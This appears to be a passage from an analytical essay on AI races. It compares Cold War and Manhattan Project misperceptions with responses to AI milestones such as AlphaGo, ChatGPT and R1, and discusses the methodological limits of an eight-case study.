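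The supposed "missile gap" sped up the American programme, but it can't explain everything that followed. The United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning that the gap did not exist. A programme that has money, factories and supporters can continue after the fear that started it has gone.

American scientists made a similar mistake about the German atomic bomb. Germany had discovered fission and had a uranium project, so the fear was reasonable. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about it. German leaders decided in 1942 not to attempt a large programme, but the Americans didn't know this, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project had cost about 0.4% of a year's national output. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

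In both cases, the will to spend grew (the motivational effect) without the information a real demonstration would have provided (the informational effect). Germany had not shown anyone a bomb, nor had the Soviet Union shown anyone hundreds of missiles. Sputnik did demonstrate a powerful rocket, which made it easier to believe that the Soviets had the missiles.

But fear alone was not enough to produce the Manhattan Project. Einstein's warning reached Roosevelt in 1939, but he did not approve a serious programme until October 1941, after British scientists had worked out that a bomb was practical. Although the Americans were wrong about their rival, they were right about the physics. A state that was wrong about both would probably have spent its money and given up, and historians would have less reason to remember the attempt.

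Leaders could easily make such mistakes about AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster and more open race could be safer, because prolonged uncertainty invites miscalculation. The race model supports her only in part, since openness can also reveal that the rivals are dangerously close.

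Rivals may not believe accurate information either. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow AI development. The state newspaper *China Daily* described his call as an attempt to blunt China's progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper had its own reasons for saying this, but an official who already suspects a rival could easily read even an honest warning the same way.

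### The limits of eight cases

Eight milestones are too few to choose confidently among six explanations. If each explanation matched each case only by the toss of a coin, the chance that at least one would fit six or more of the eight cases would still be about 61%. Combining explanations, as with the three conditions for governments above, makes a good fit by chance even more likely.

The choice of cases also favours certain answers. ChatGPT is famous partly because rivals reacted to it, so any study of famous milestones will include it. GPT-3 is famous because its importance became clear after later systems appeared, which makes rivals' slow response look like a mistake. Researchers rarely go back to results that drew no response and led nowhere. Even some well-known achievements are missing here, such as IBM Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and the protein-structure predictions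 of DeepMind's AlphaFold in 2020. A better study would start from a list of results that experts thought important at the time, then look for responses to each.

Hindsight affects how people describe the cases too. Rauchfleisch and colleagues call ChatGPT's launch a media event carefully staged to create a spectacle. But according to Gwern, nobody at OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be, which suggests that the launch looks much better planned now than it did then. Rauchfleisch and colleagues also list Microsoft's use of the technology in its products as a reason for the public reaction, but Microsoft introduced its new version of Bing a few days after the period they studied. AlphaGo has attracted similar embellishment. Newsweek (2019) described "most of China watching" Ke Jie lose, despite the ban on live broadcasts.

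Anyone who fills in a table like the one above already knows how rivals responded, which can bias the entries. They might conclude that the use of GPT-3 was hard to see because governments did so little, and then explain the governments' inaction by the hidden use. A fairer method would be to have people code each milestone from documents written in its first weeks, without telling them what rivals did next.

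The cases also influenced one another, since a response to one milestone could itself alarm a rival. China published its national plan 16 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, though AlphaGo's part in prompting it is uncertain. Triolo and Goodrich record that by September 2017 China had an office to carry out the plan, with the science ministry and 15 other agencies. Some observers then described the plan itself as a Sputnik moment for Washington, according to the South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations used China's strategy to argue for a surge of American money and attention like the one that launched the space race.

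Earlier milestones had therefore already changed the rivals that might have responded to later ones. Google could answer ChatGPT in months because it had spent years on language models. When R1 appeared, American companies were already spending heavily and Washington had restricted chip sales to China for more than two years. By 2026 the leading companies were putting most of their effort into the next model anyway, so they could add little in response to Mythos Preview and Astra. The weak visible response to those two models doesn't show that they would have failed to provoke the rivals of 2012, which were much less prepared.
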